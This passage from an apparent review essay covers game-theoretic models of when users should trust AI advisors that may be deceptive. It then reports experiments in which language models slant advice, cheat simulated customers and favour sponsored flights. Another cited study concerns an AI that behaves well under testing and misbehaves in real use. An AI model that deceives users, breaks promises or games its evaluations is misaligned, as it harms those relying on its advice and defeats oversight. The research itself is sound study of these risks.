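Suppose a recommendation earns either type of advisor 1 point more than raw data, because it has more influence on the surgeon. Truthful advisors' recommendations are wrong 10% of the time and deceptive advisors' 40%. After a wrong recommendation, the advisor loses the surgeon's future trust, which is worth 5 points. If the surgeon draws no conclusion from the format, a truthful advisor expects to gain 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points by recommending, while a deceptive one expects 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1, a loss of 1 point. Truthful advisors would therefore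 recommend, and deceptive ones would send data.

That pattern would end if the surgeon noticed it. An advisor that sent bare data would then lose all 5 points of trust, while a deceptive advisor that made a recommendation would lose only 2 on average, so it would recommend too. Sending data is safer only as long as truthful advisors also do it. They would if future trust were worth 20 points, because they would then lose more from even a 10% error rate than they gained by recommending. Both types could then send only data, and the surgeon would get no advice.

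Scoring advisors against outcomes doesn't guarantee honest recommendations either. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study experts who want only to look well informed and whose audience compares their reports with what happens. In the cases the paper focuses on, these experts shift their reports towards what people already expect.

For example, suppose 80% of patients with certain symptoms have appendicitis, and an AI's reading of their tests is right 70% of the time. If the reading points away from appendicitis, the probability of appendicitis is still 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%. An AI whose goal is to be proved right will therefore say "appendicitis" whatever its reading, and the surgeon's estimate will stay at 80%. In the simplest version of Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, an expert this accurate reports its reading truthfully only if between 30% and 70% of patients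 have the condition. Providing the test results with the recommendation, as in Swaminathan and Danks's example, would reduce this problem if the surgeon could interpret them.

Disclosing data can also damage an advisor's reputation, even when the data can't be forged. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) models an advisor that may or may not have a verifiable result and wants to look unbiased. Suppose 60% of advisors are aligned. Biased advisors have a result 60% of the time, perhaps because they order more scans in search of reasons to operate, while aligned ones have a result only 30% of the time. If every advisor disclosed any result it had, showing one would lower the surgeon's belief that the advisor was aligned from 0.6 to 0.43, and showing none would raise it to 0.72.

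Orzach shows that if advisors care enough about their reputation, both types may withhold a result even when sharing it would make everyone better off. If aligned advisors are more likely to have results, a strong concern for reputation can instead lead both types to disclose everything.

Full disclosure is also possible in both cases if advisors can commit to a disclosure policy before they see the data. The user can then judge an advisor by its policy and treat any policy short of full disclosure as a sign of bias. Orzach's example is a researcher who registers in advance which results a paper will include. Similarly, before anyone runs the tests, a hospital could fix the list of results its AI must show, so that users could infer nothing about the AI's motives from its showing an unwelcome result.

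## How should a user act when the types cannot be told apart?

If a user has no idea what a deceptive advisor would do, she should take moderate reports at face value and discount extreme ones. If she has only two options and no evidence of her own, she should either follow all of the advice or ignore all of it, depending on how likely the advisor is to be truthful.

In the pooling equilibria described earlier, the user knew how each type behaved. A surgeon with a new AI system knows less. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, assume that she knows only the probability, p, that the advisor is truthful. A truthful advisor reports what it believes, such as a 70% chance of appendicitis, while a deceptive one may report anything. She judges each way of using the reports by the payoff it guarantees:

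p × (payoff if the advisor is truthful) + (1 − p) × (lowest possible payoff if it is deceptive)

She plans for the worst case because she can't rule out any behaviour, not because she thinks the AI is trying to harm her.

### The trust region

Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best policy always amounts to choosing a trust region, a set of reports that the user takes at face value. If a report falls inside the region, she combines it with her own evidence by Bayes' rule and takes the best action. If it falls outside, she acts as if the advisor had reported the belief on the region's edge that would serve her best if the actual report were true.

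With two possible states, a report is a single probability and the region is an interval. If the region runs from 0.24 to 0.76, the user treats reports of 0.80 and 0.99 both as 0.76.

In one of the paper's examples, a doctor decides whether a patient needs further tests. The patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy, and the doctor gets 1 point for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. The AI's honest belief is equally likely to be any probability from 0 to 1. The doctor has separate evidence that is just as informative. When p is above 1/2, the lower edge of her trust region is

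(√((1 − p)(1 + 2p)) − (1 − p)) / 2p

and the upper edge is 1 minus that.

| Chance that the advisor is truthful | Trust region |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None (she ignores the advisor) |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 |

The user should discount extreme reports because they are the ones a deceptive advisor would use. If the doctor believed every report, a deceptive advisor that thought a patient was probably healthy could do the most harm by reporting that illness was certain. Truthful advisors are hardly ever certain, so nearly all such reports would be deceptive.

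With the cap at 0.76, a deceptive advisor gains nothing by reporting a higher number. When p is 0.9, truthful advisors report more than 0.76 for 24% of patients, of whom 88% are sick. In the worst case, deceptive advisors do so whenever they think the patient is more likely healthy than sick. That is half of their patients, of whom 25% are sick. After a report above 0.76, the probability of illness is therefore

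(0.9 × 0.24 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.76

The cap is thus the belief that Bayes' rule would produce if the user knew the deceptive advisor's strategy, so she has no reason to abandon it once a report arrives. In this equilibrium, only truthful advisors send moderate reports, because a deceptive advisor would do less harm by sending them.

If the doctor's own evidence gives a 20% chance of illness and the AI reports 95%, taking the report at face value would raise her estimate to 83%, and she would order tests. With the cap, her estimate rises only to 44%, and she doesn't order them. If missing an illness is worse than testing a healthy patient, the region shifts upwards, so she trusts high reports more and low reports less.

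### How likely must the advisor be to tell the truth?

With two states, advice is worthless to a user this cautious if the probability p that the advisor is truthful is one half or less. Suppose the advisor knows whether the patient is sick. If p is 0.5, a deceptive advisor can make the advice no better than a coin toss by always lying. If p is 0.4, it can do the same by lying five times in six. If p is above 0.5, the advice is better than a coin toss even if a deceptive advisor always lies.

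Deceptive advisors have more difficulty making advice worthless when there are many possible states. Suppose there are K possible diagnoses, the advisor knows the right one, and a share p of advisors are truthful. The advice is worthless only if the chance of hearing each diagnosis is the same whatever the patient has. Truthful advisors always name the right diagnosis, so that chance must be at least p for each one. The K chances add up to 1, so the advice can be worthless only if p is at most 1/K. With ten equally likely diagnoses and four in five advisors deceptive (p = 0.2), a user who always accepts the diagnosis she hears is right at least 20% of the time, compared with 10% if she guesses.

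Dworczak and Smolin prove that if the advisor has finitely many possible beliefs, the threshold lies between 1/N and 1/2, where N is the number of states. It equals 1/N when, for example, the advisor always knows the state. These thresholds apply when all information is useful to the user, meaning that any spread in her beliefs improves her decisions on average.

Adding states doesn't always lower the threshold. In another of the paper's examples, the advisor's beliefs are spread evenly around a central point. A deceptive advisor can then always report the belief opposite its own, and the threshold stays at one half however many states there are.

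### When there are only two actions

Suppose a surgeon must operate or wait, and has no evidence of her own. Seventy percent of patients like this one have appendicitis, and the AI knows which ones. She gets 1 point for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one.

Without advice, the surgeon operates on everyone and is right 70% of the time. If she follows the advice, she is right whenever the advisor is truthful, which has probability p, but a deceptive advisor could make her wrong every time. Following the advice therefore guarantees her an accuracy of only p, which is better than operating on everyone only if p is above 0.7.

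More generally, let G be the average gain from operating instead of waiting, counting only patients for whom the advisor's information favours operating. Let L be the average loss from operating on the other patients, with both averages taken over all patients. The surgeon should follow the advice if

p > max(G, L) / (G + L)

Here G is 0.7 and L is 0.3. Except at the threshold itself, her trust region contains either every report or none.

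This is consistent with the one-half result. If p is 0.6 and deceptive advisors always lie, advice to operate raises the probability of appendicitis from 0.70 to 0.78, while advice to wait lowers it to 0.61. The advice is informative, but it has no value to her because she would operate either way.

A surgeon's own evidence can make the AI's advice valuable. Suppose her physical examination is normal for 40% of patients with appendicitis and 80% of those without. A normal result still leaves a 54% probability of appendicitis, so the examination alone would never lead her to wait. But she could wait when the examination is normal and the AI also advises waiting. A truthful advisor would then spare 24% of all patients an unnecessary operation, while a deceptive one could make her miss appendicitis in up to 28%. If p is the probability that the advisor is truthful, this policy is worthwhile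 when 0.24p is greater than 0.28(1 − p), so the threshold for p falls from 0.7 to about 0.54.

A hospital could also lower the threshold by limiting how often the AI can recommend each action. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who fixes the share of patients to treat and lets an AI choose which ones. In the surgeon's case, the hospital could make the AI recommend waiting for exactly 30% of patients. A truthful AI would still be right every time. A deceptive one would send home 30% of patients who need surgery and have her operate on the 30% who don't, but she would be right about the other 40%. Following the advice then pays if

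p + 0.4(1 − p) > 0.7, so p > 0.5

The hospital can enforce this rule by counting recommendations, without knowing which ones are right. But the rule works only over many patients, and only if the hospital knows their overall rate of appendicitis.

A hospital can also restrict what the AI sees. In the 2025 version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang consider a population in which 25% need treatment. If the AI receives only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause at most that 1% to be wrongly treated. The restriction limits the benefit of a truthful AI in the same way.

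### A probability or an instruction?

To see how much the format matters, suppose the AI in the first example could give the doctor either a probability of illness or only an instruction to test or not, based on whether it thinks illness is more likely than not. The table applies the model to both formats and gives the share of decisions she gets right.

| How the doctor uses the AI | AI always truthful | Guaranteed if p is 0.9 |
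|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Obeys the instruction | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Weighs the instruction against her own evidence | 81.3% | 79.0% |
| Combines the probability with her own evidence, at face value | 83.3% | 77.5% |
| Combines the probability with her own evidence, capped if p is below 1 | 83.3% | 79.7% |

Most of the benefit comes from the user combining the AI's view with her own evidence, which she can do to some extent even with an instruction. A probability also shows how sure the AI is, which helps when her evidence points the other way. But if one advisor in ten may be deceptive, taking probabilities at face value is worse than weighing instructions, because a deceptive advisor can exaggerate a probability but not an instruction such as "test". Even with the cap, the advantage of a probability is less than one percentage point.

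The model also assumes that the doctor's evidence is independent of the AI's once the patient's condition is fixed. If both have read the same X-ray, a doctor who combines their conclusions would count some evidence twice, as the radiologists described earlier did. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) describes another problem, citing a proof by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez that an expert who trusts an AI more when it reports higher confidence may never reach the best decisions, even if its confidence scores are accurate on average.

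In this model, a user should also withhold her private knowledge from the AI. She can combine it with the report herself, and a deceptive advisor that knew it could choose a more damaging report. The model leaves out that, in practice, an AI may need a doctor's examination notes to interpret a scan properly. Test results that the user can check would give a deceptive advisor less scope to lie than either format.

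### Where the probability comes from

The trust region depends on p, which a user may have no good way to learn, even by testing the AI. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) analyses a misaligned AI that can sometimes recognise when it is in real use. Such an AI can behave well in every test and misbehave only when it is sure the task is real, so more tests would not help catch it.

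Tests are more useful if the AI can't tell them from real tasks. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 model by Chen and colleagues in which the AI also has imperfect memory. With enough tests, misaligned AIs either slip up or behave well to avoid detection.

Intuition is not a reliable guide to an advisor's type. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports experimental evidence that people project human preferences, especially their own, onto generative AI, and shows how this can distort decisions about what to delegate.

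The doctor has some margin for error. If she uses the cap for a p of 0.9, her guarantee is still better than what she would get by ignoring the AI, as long as the true p is above about 0.73.

### Worst case or ordinary bias?

Planning for the worst makes a user discard useful advice if the advisor has only an ordinary bias. The AI that was biased towards antibiotic doses 0.12 too high still more than halved the surgeon's mean squared error by saying "low" or "high". If she assumed it might say anything and had no chance of being truthful, she would ignore it and lose that benefit.

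The opposite mistake is worse. If she assumed a bias of 0.12 but the advisor aimed to maximise her error, it would say "high" for patients who needed little and "low" for those who needed a lot. Her error would rise to 0.29, more than three times what it would be without advice.

The two kinds of advisor also distort different reports. An advisor with an ordinary upward bias gives vaguer advice towards the top of the scale. In the trust-region equilibrium, moderate reports are exact, but from a report beyond either edge the user can infer only that the truth probably lies in that direction.

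A user who knows roughly what an AI's goals are can therefore be less cautious. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating particular kinds of problem to a moderately misaligned AI can be rational if its greater accuracy or wider range of options brings large enough gains. The worst-case rule makes more sense when the user can't tell the direction of the AI's bias and a mistake would be hard to reverse.

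### Asking a second AI

A surgeon who doubts the hospital's AI might consult her own AI assistant. But the hospital's AI may anticipate this, especially if it can ask the same assistant the same question. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an advisor that adjusts its recommendation to offset what the user's personal AI is likely to tell her.

The advisor wants her to choose a dose r. Her initial estimate is m, and her personal AI recommends s. Let a be the weight she gives the advisor relative to her own estimate, t the weight she gives the personal AI relative to the other two combined, and q the chance that she consults it. The advisor's best recommendation is

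r + (r − m)/a + Δ(r − s), where Δ = (1 + 1/a) × qt / ((1 − q)(1 + t)² + q)

The second term offsets her initial estimate, and the third offsets the personal AI.

For example, suppose the right dose is 0.6, and the advisor's goal is for the user to give it. Her initial estimate is 0.5, her personal AI's estimate is 0.4, and she weights all opinions equally. If she consults the personal AI half the time, the advisor recommends 0.76. She then gives 0.63 if she doesn't consult the personal AI and 0.55 if she does. The advisor exaggerates even though it shares her goal, and its single recommendation can't produce the right dose in both cases.

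If the advisor could predict that she would consult the personal AI, it would recommend 0.9, and the average of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 would be the correct 0.6. But an advisor with other aims can also exploit this prediction. Suppose the personal AI correctly estimates 0.6 and the hospital's AI aims for 0.7. If she always consults both, the hospital's AI can recommend 1.0, and she will average 0.5, 1.0 and 0.6 to get 0.7. An accurate second opinion does not protect her if the advisor can predict both what it will be and that she will ask for it.

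These results depend on the user taking recommendations at face value. If she knew the advisor's rule, and the advisor was aiming for the right dose, she could work back from 0.76 to 0.6. When well-meaning advisors exaggerate, they also undermine the trust region, which relies on truthful advisors reporting exactly what they believe.

Liu and Sinchaisri ran an experiment in which 69 participants in a university course made forecasts in the role of city managers and could revise them after receiving advice. The researchers wrote the recommendations in advance and labelled them as coming from a workplace AI or a personal AI. When participants saw advice under both labels, the weights in their final forecasts were 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the workplace AI and 0.28 on the personal AI.

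In some rounds, the errors in the workplace AI's and personal AI's recommendations were equal and opposite, so the average of the two recommendations was exactly right. Participants' average error was 24.9 in these rounds, compared with 30.3 with unadjusted advice, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants still made errors partly because they gave weight to their own first forecasts.

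Participants also differed in whether they sought a second opinion. In two rounds where they had to type a four-character code to see the personal AI's advice, 28 never did so, 29 did so both times and only 12 did so once. A hospital AI that recorded each surgeon's habits might therefore predict fairly well whether she would consult another system.

Using several AIs with different faults may protect the user better. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that competition between misaligned AIs can serve a user about as well as a perfectly aligned one if her goals are approximately a weighted mix of theirs. For example, a surgeon who wants to cure infections without causing side effects might consult one AI that optimizes only for cures and another that optimizes only for avoiding side effects. If both were biased toward higher doses than she wanted, no mix of their goals would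 match hers, so the result would not apply.

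## What do language models do when they are the advisor?

Language models readily slant their advice when a prompt gives them a reason to, but the harm to the user varies. In the dose game, they add their bias to the right answer so consistently that a user who knew the bias could subtract it. In simulated markets where they can profit by cheating customers, they do so unless prompted to care about more than their own payoff.

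### The truth plus the bias

*Truthful AI Advisors* tests eight language models as advisors in Crawford and Sobel's game, which the antibiotic example is based on. Each prompt gave the model the true value (a number between 0 and 1), its bias and its own goal, and asked for a single message to the user. Some prompts told the model to maximise its own payoff, some stressed accurate and honest communication, and some did neither. The researchers used five biases from 0 to 0.12, with the same 200 true values for each. They made 39,569 calls to the models, including those for later additions to the design.

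With no bias, the models reported the true value. Otherwise, they typically reported the true value plus the bias, so they reported a correct dose of 0.50 as 0.62 when the bias was 0.12. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the true value plus the bias, even though a third of the prompts stressed honesty.

These reports reveal far more than the theory predicts. The researchers scored them from 0, where a message conveys nothing, to 1, where it shows which twentieth of the range contains the true value. At a bias of 0.01, the models averaged 0.96, while the most informative equilibrium would score 0.53. At a bias of 0.12, the models averaged 0.82 and the equilibrium would score 0.18. The models therefore revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the equilibrium would. These averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the format rules in 16% of its responses.

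Whether such a report is honest depends on who reads it. A surgeon who knows that the AI adds 0.12 can subtract it and give exactly the right dose, but one who takes 0.62 literally gives the dose the AI wants. The prompts didn't specify which kind of user the model faced, so the same report could be a convention the user understands or an attempt to exploit a trusting user. Even the trusting surgeon would do better than a sophisticated one does in equilibrium. Her mean squared error would be at most 0.0144, compared with 0.035 for the sophisticated surgeon, who hears only "low" or "high".

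### Could the models have been vaguer?

The researchers simulated the user with a program that learned from each model's messages how to estimate the true value, so it corrected for any constant exaggeration. With this user, the equilibrium's broad intervals would have left the models worse off than exact values did, so the models' precision is weak evidence of honesty. The researchers acknowledge this and say that the results don't show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

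To test whether the models could play the equilibrium, the researchers told them how many intervals it has. Four of the eight were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. These stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four did so in at most 0.5%. Following the hint raised the advisor's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

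A model might state the right intervals because it had worked them out or because it remembered the formula, which is standard in economics. The researchers therefore gave the models a number of intervals two higher than the correct one, which is too many for any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode the instruction and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5, which had done well with the correct number, mostly replied with bare labels such as "Interval 9".

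An error in the analysis initially hid the reasoning models' success. The program playing the user took the first number in each message and converted it to an estimate with the same formula. This worked while messages contained only a reported value. After the hint, some messages said "Interval 7" and others gave a range such as 0.51 to 0.74, so the program treated 7 and 0.51 as values on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct intervals in 80% of its messages, but the program found only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. The corrected program found six intervals and a score of 0.54. The researchers also added a check that searches the text for correct intervals without estimating anything.

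### What happens when the user can check some claims

In the dose game, nobody can check the advisor's report. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces MixTalk, a game in which the user can check some claims but not others. The advisor knows 12 or 24 facts about, for example, a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It decides which facts to state and whether to state them truthfully, and each claim slightly reduces its payoff. Half of the facts are checkable, and the user can check a few claims about them in exchange for a lower payoff. She then estimates all of the facts. The advisor wants some of her estimates to be accurate and others to be too favourable, and it receives a penalty if she catches it in a lie.

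Five models played both roles against one another, with 90 rounds for each pairing in each size of game. The table shows how they behaved as advisors in the game with 12 facts. Omission is the share of facts left out, weighted by their importance to the advisor. The two columns on false claims combine how far the claims were from the truth with how much they mattered. Payoffs could range from −1 to 1.

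| Advisor | Omission | False claims the user could check | False claims she could not check | Advisor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

Of the four models that lied, three lied more about facts the user couldn't check. GPT-4.1 mini didn't lie, but it left out about half of what mattered. Its payoff was only 0.06 below the best advisor's, so lying may not have gained the others much, although the models also differed in how well they argued. With 24 facts, every model left out at least half.

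Mahmud and colleagues then varied how much the user could check, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the advisor and GPT-5 mini as the user. When the user couldn't check anything and claims carried no penalty, the advisor lied much more about both kinds of fact. When she automatically learned the truth about every fact the advisor mentioned, it almost stopped lying about checkable facts but omitted more. Her estimates were most accurate in this second version and least accurate when she could check nothing. These results are in the direction disclosure theory predicts, but they come from only one pair of models.

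The models playing the user hardly ever assumed the worst about omitted facts, as the unravelling argument implies they should. With 24 facts, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini estimated the missing facts at close to their average values. This comparison needs some caution because claims cost money, so an advisor could also have stayed silent to save it.

Mahmud and colleagues also tried to improve the user by prompting. For each round, they identified the model that did best as the user, then calculated how often these winners checked each kind of claim and how much they spent. They gave Grok 4.1 Fast these figures and a spending limit. In the game with 24 facts, its payoff as the user rose by 6.5%, and its shortfall from the best user in each round fell by 24% against its most difficult opponent. With 12 facts, the changes were only 0.8% and 5%.

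Most of the gain came from spending less on checks rather than from better judgement. The researchers also reused the advisors' original messages, so the advisors could not respond to the user checking less. They might have lied more if they had known.

### Experts who sell what they recommend

A mechanic who says a car needs a new gearbox may also be selling the gearbox, and the owner may never learn whether the car needed it. Economists call such services credence goods. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) simulated a market for them in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) played four experts and four customers.

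Each customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 points and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 points to the customer. The experts set their prices before she chooses an expert, and she gets 1.6 points if she chooses none. The expert she chooses can then cheat by giving the wrong treatment, or by giving the cheap one and charging for the expensive one.

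Erlei varied both the objective in the expert's prompt and the rules of the market, and ran 40 markets for each combination.

| Objective in the prompt | No rules | Must charge for the treatment given | Must solve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dishonest | Dishonest | Dishonest |
| Maximise own payoff | Dishonest | Dishonest | Dishonest |
| Fairness between expert and customer | Honest | Honest about half the time | Honest |
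| Maximise the total payoff of both | Honest | Honest | Overcharges 92% of the time |

The 92% shows that the model followed its objective literally. Overcharging moves money from the customer to the expert without changing the total, so an expert that cares only about the total has no reason to avoid it.

These results are not enough to conclude that the model is dishonest by default. Even when the model had no objective, its prompt included an instruction to find a strategy for the game and, unless the rules required it to solve the customer's problem, a statement that it had no legal obligation to do so. This wording may have suggested cheating. The first two columns also show only what the experts planned, because no AI customer approached an expert under those rules.

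Human experts in the same game were more honest than the model was when given no objective or a selfish one. Between 15% and 20% chose to overcharge, although about 30% planned to cheat at least one customer. Human customers also trusted human experts more. With no rules, 66% approached a human expert, compared with 44% to 50% for an AI told to maximise its own payoff. When experts had to solve the problem, the rates were about equal, at 77% to 78%.

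One version of the experiment shows that an AI can signal honesty and then act dishonestly. Erlei gave the selfish AI data on how earlier human players had behaved, and required it to charge for the treatment it gave. It set prices of 4 and 8, which earned it 2 points on either treatment. These prices suggest honesty, because the expert gains nothing by choosing the wrong treatment, and 67% of human customers approached it. They would have averaged 4 points with an honest expert at these prices. But the AI gave everyone the cheap treatment, even though this earned it nothing extra, and customers averaged 1 point, less than they would have got by staying away.

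Customers can avoid this problem if they can see the AI's objective. In another version, human experts could hand their decisions to an AI and choose its objective. A large share told it to maximise the total payoff. When customers could see the chosen objective, these experts attracted far more customers than selfish experts did, and the market did better than one with only human experts. The improvement disappeared when customers couldn't see the objective.

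In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the simulations with GPT-5.1 in every role. Experts with no objective or a selfish one still planned to cheat. Telling them to care about fairness or the total payoff nearly ended the cheating, apart from some unnecessary expensive treatments. When the same players interacted for 16 rounds, prices fell and customers entered the market, but the cheating continued.

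Letting customers recognise experts from earlier rounds made little difference to honesty. Experts with no objective planned to undertreat big problems about 6 percentage points less often, while selfish ones barely changed. Customers paid attention to prices instead of punishing experts who had cheated them. When the experts were selfish and customers could recognise them, customers earned only about half what they would have earned by staying away. An advisor has little reason to protect its reputation if its customers come back anyway. Theory also predicts that purely selfish experts will cheat throughout if everyone knows which round is the last.

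### Why the results differ

The models responded strongly to the goals in their prompts and less reliably to how much they could gain. Erlei's AI undertreated customers for no profit, and the model in the Confidence Game similarly bluffed in settings where no report could change its earnings. In the dose game, rewording the prompt made almost no difference, probably because every version gave the model the same biased goal.

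Experiments on advertising show a similar pattern. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, told 23 models to act as assistants on a flight-booking site and encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines. Eighteen of them recommended a sponsored flight in more than 50% of trials, even though another flight cost about half as much. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

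In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 models, most of which the original had not tested. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they also varied the site's commission and the customer's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points. The model's recommendations seem to have depended on whether the customer could afford the more expensive flight, but hardly on what the site would earn.

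The exact rates depend on the scoring method. When Maier and colleagues had three models classify the same 1,000 replies, the shares of sponsored recommendations were 47%, 65% and 71%.

The experiments also differ in whether deception could succeed. The simulated user in the dose game learned each model's habits, so exaggeration gained the advisor nothing. A MixTalk user could catch some lies but not others, which gave the advisor a reason to choose its lies carefully. A credence-goods customer committed to an expert's treatment and price before she knew what they would be, so a selfish expert could usually profit by cheating her. In the flight experiments, no customer responded, so the rates measure how willing the models were to slant a recommendation, not how often they would have misled anyone.

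Asking an AI to promise honesty may not protect a user. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games, such as one where players decide how many fish to take from a shared lake. Each model received a public promise about what it would do, saw the other players' promises and then chose privately. The models broke their promises 56.6% of the time, and most models' reasoning usually didn't acknowledge this.

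This is only loosely related to advice. The researchers assigned the promises instead of letting the models choose them, and no player relied on another for information. A model that breaks an assigned promise about fishing might still keep a promise it chose to make, such as showing a surgeon every test result.

### Choosing between data and a recommendation

The studies reported here do not test whether a model chooses to send data alone or add a recommendation. In MixTalk, the advisor chooses which facts to state but does not recommend an action, and in the flight experiments the model has to make a recommendation.

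Maier and colleagues came closest by letting the user ask for a different format. They added a short instruction to the customer's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. With this instruction, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-weight models, and from 53% to zero for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

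Most of this improvement probably came from the instruction to pick the cheapest flight. A similar instruction without the table cut the rate to 2.4% for the open-weight models and 6.5% for the other two. Maier and colleagues did not test asking for the table alone, so it is unclear whether setting out the data first makes a model's recommendation more honest.
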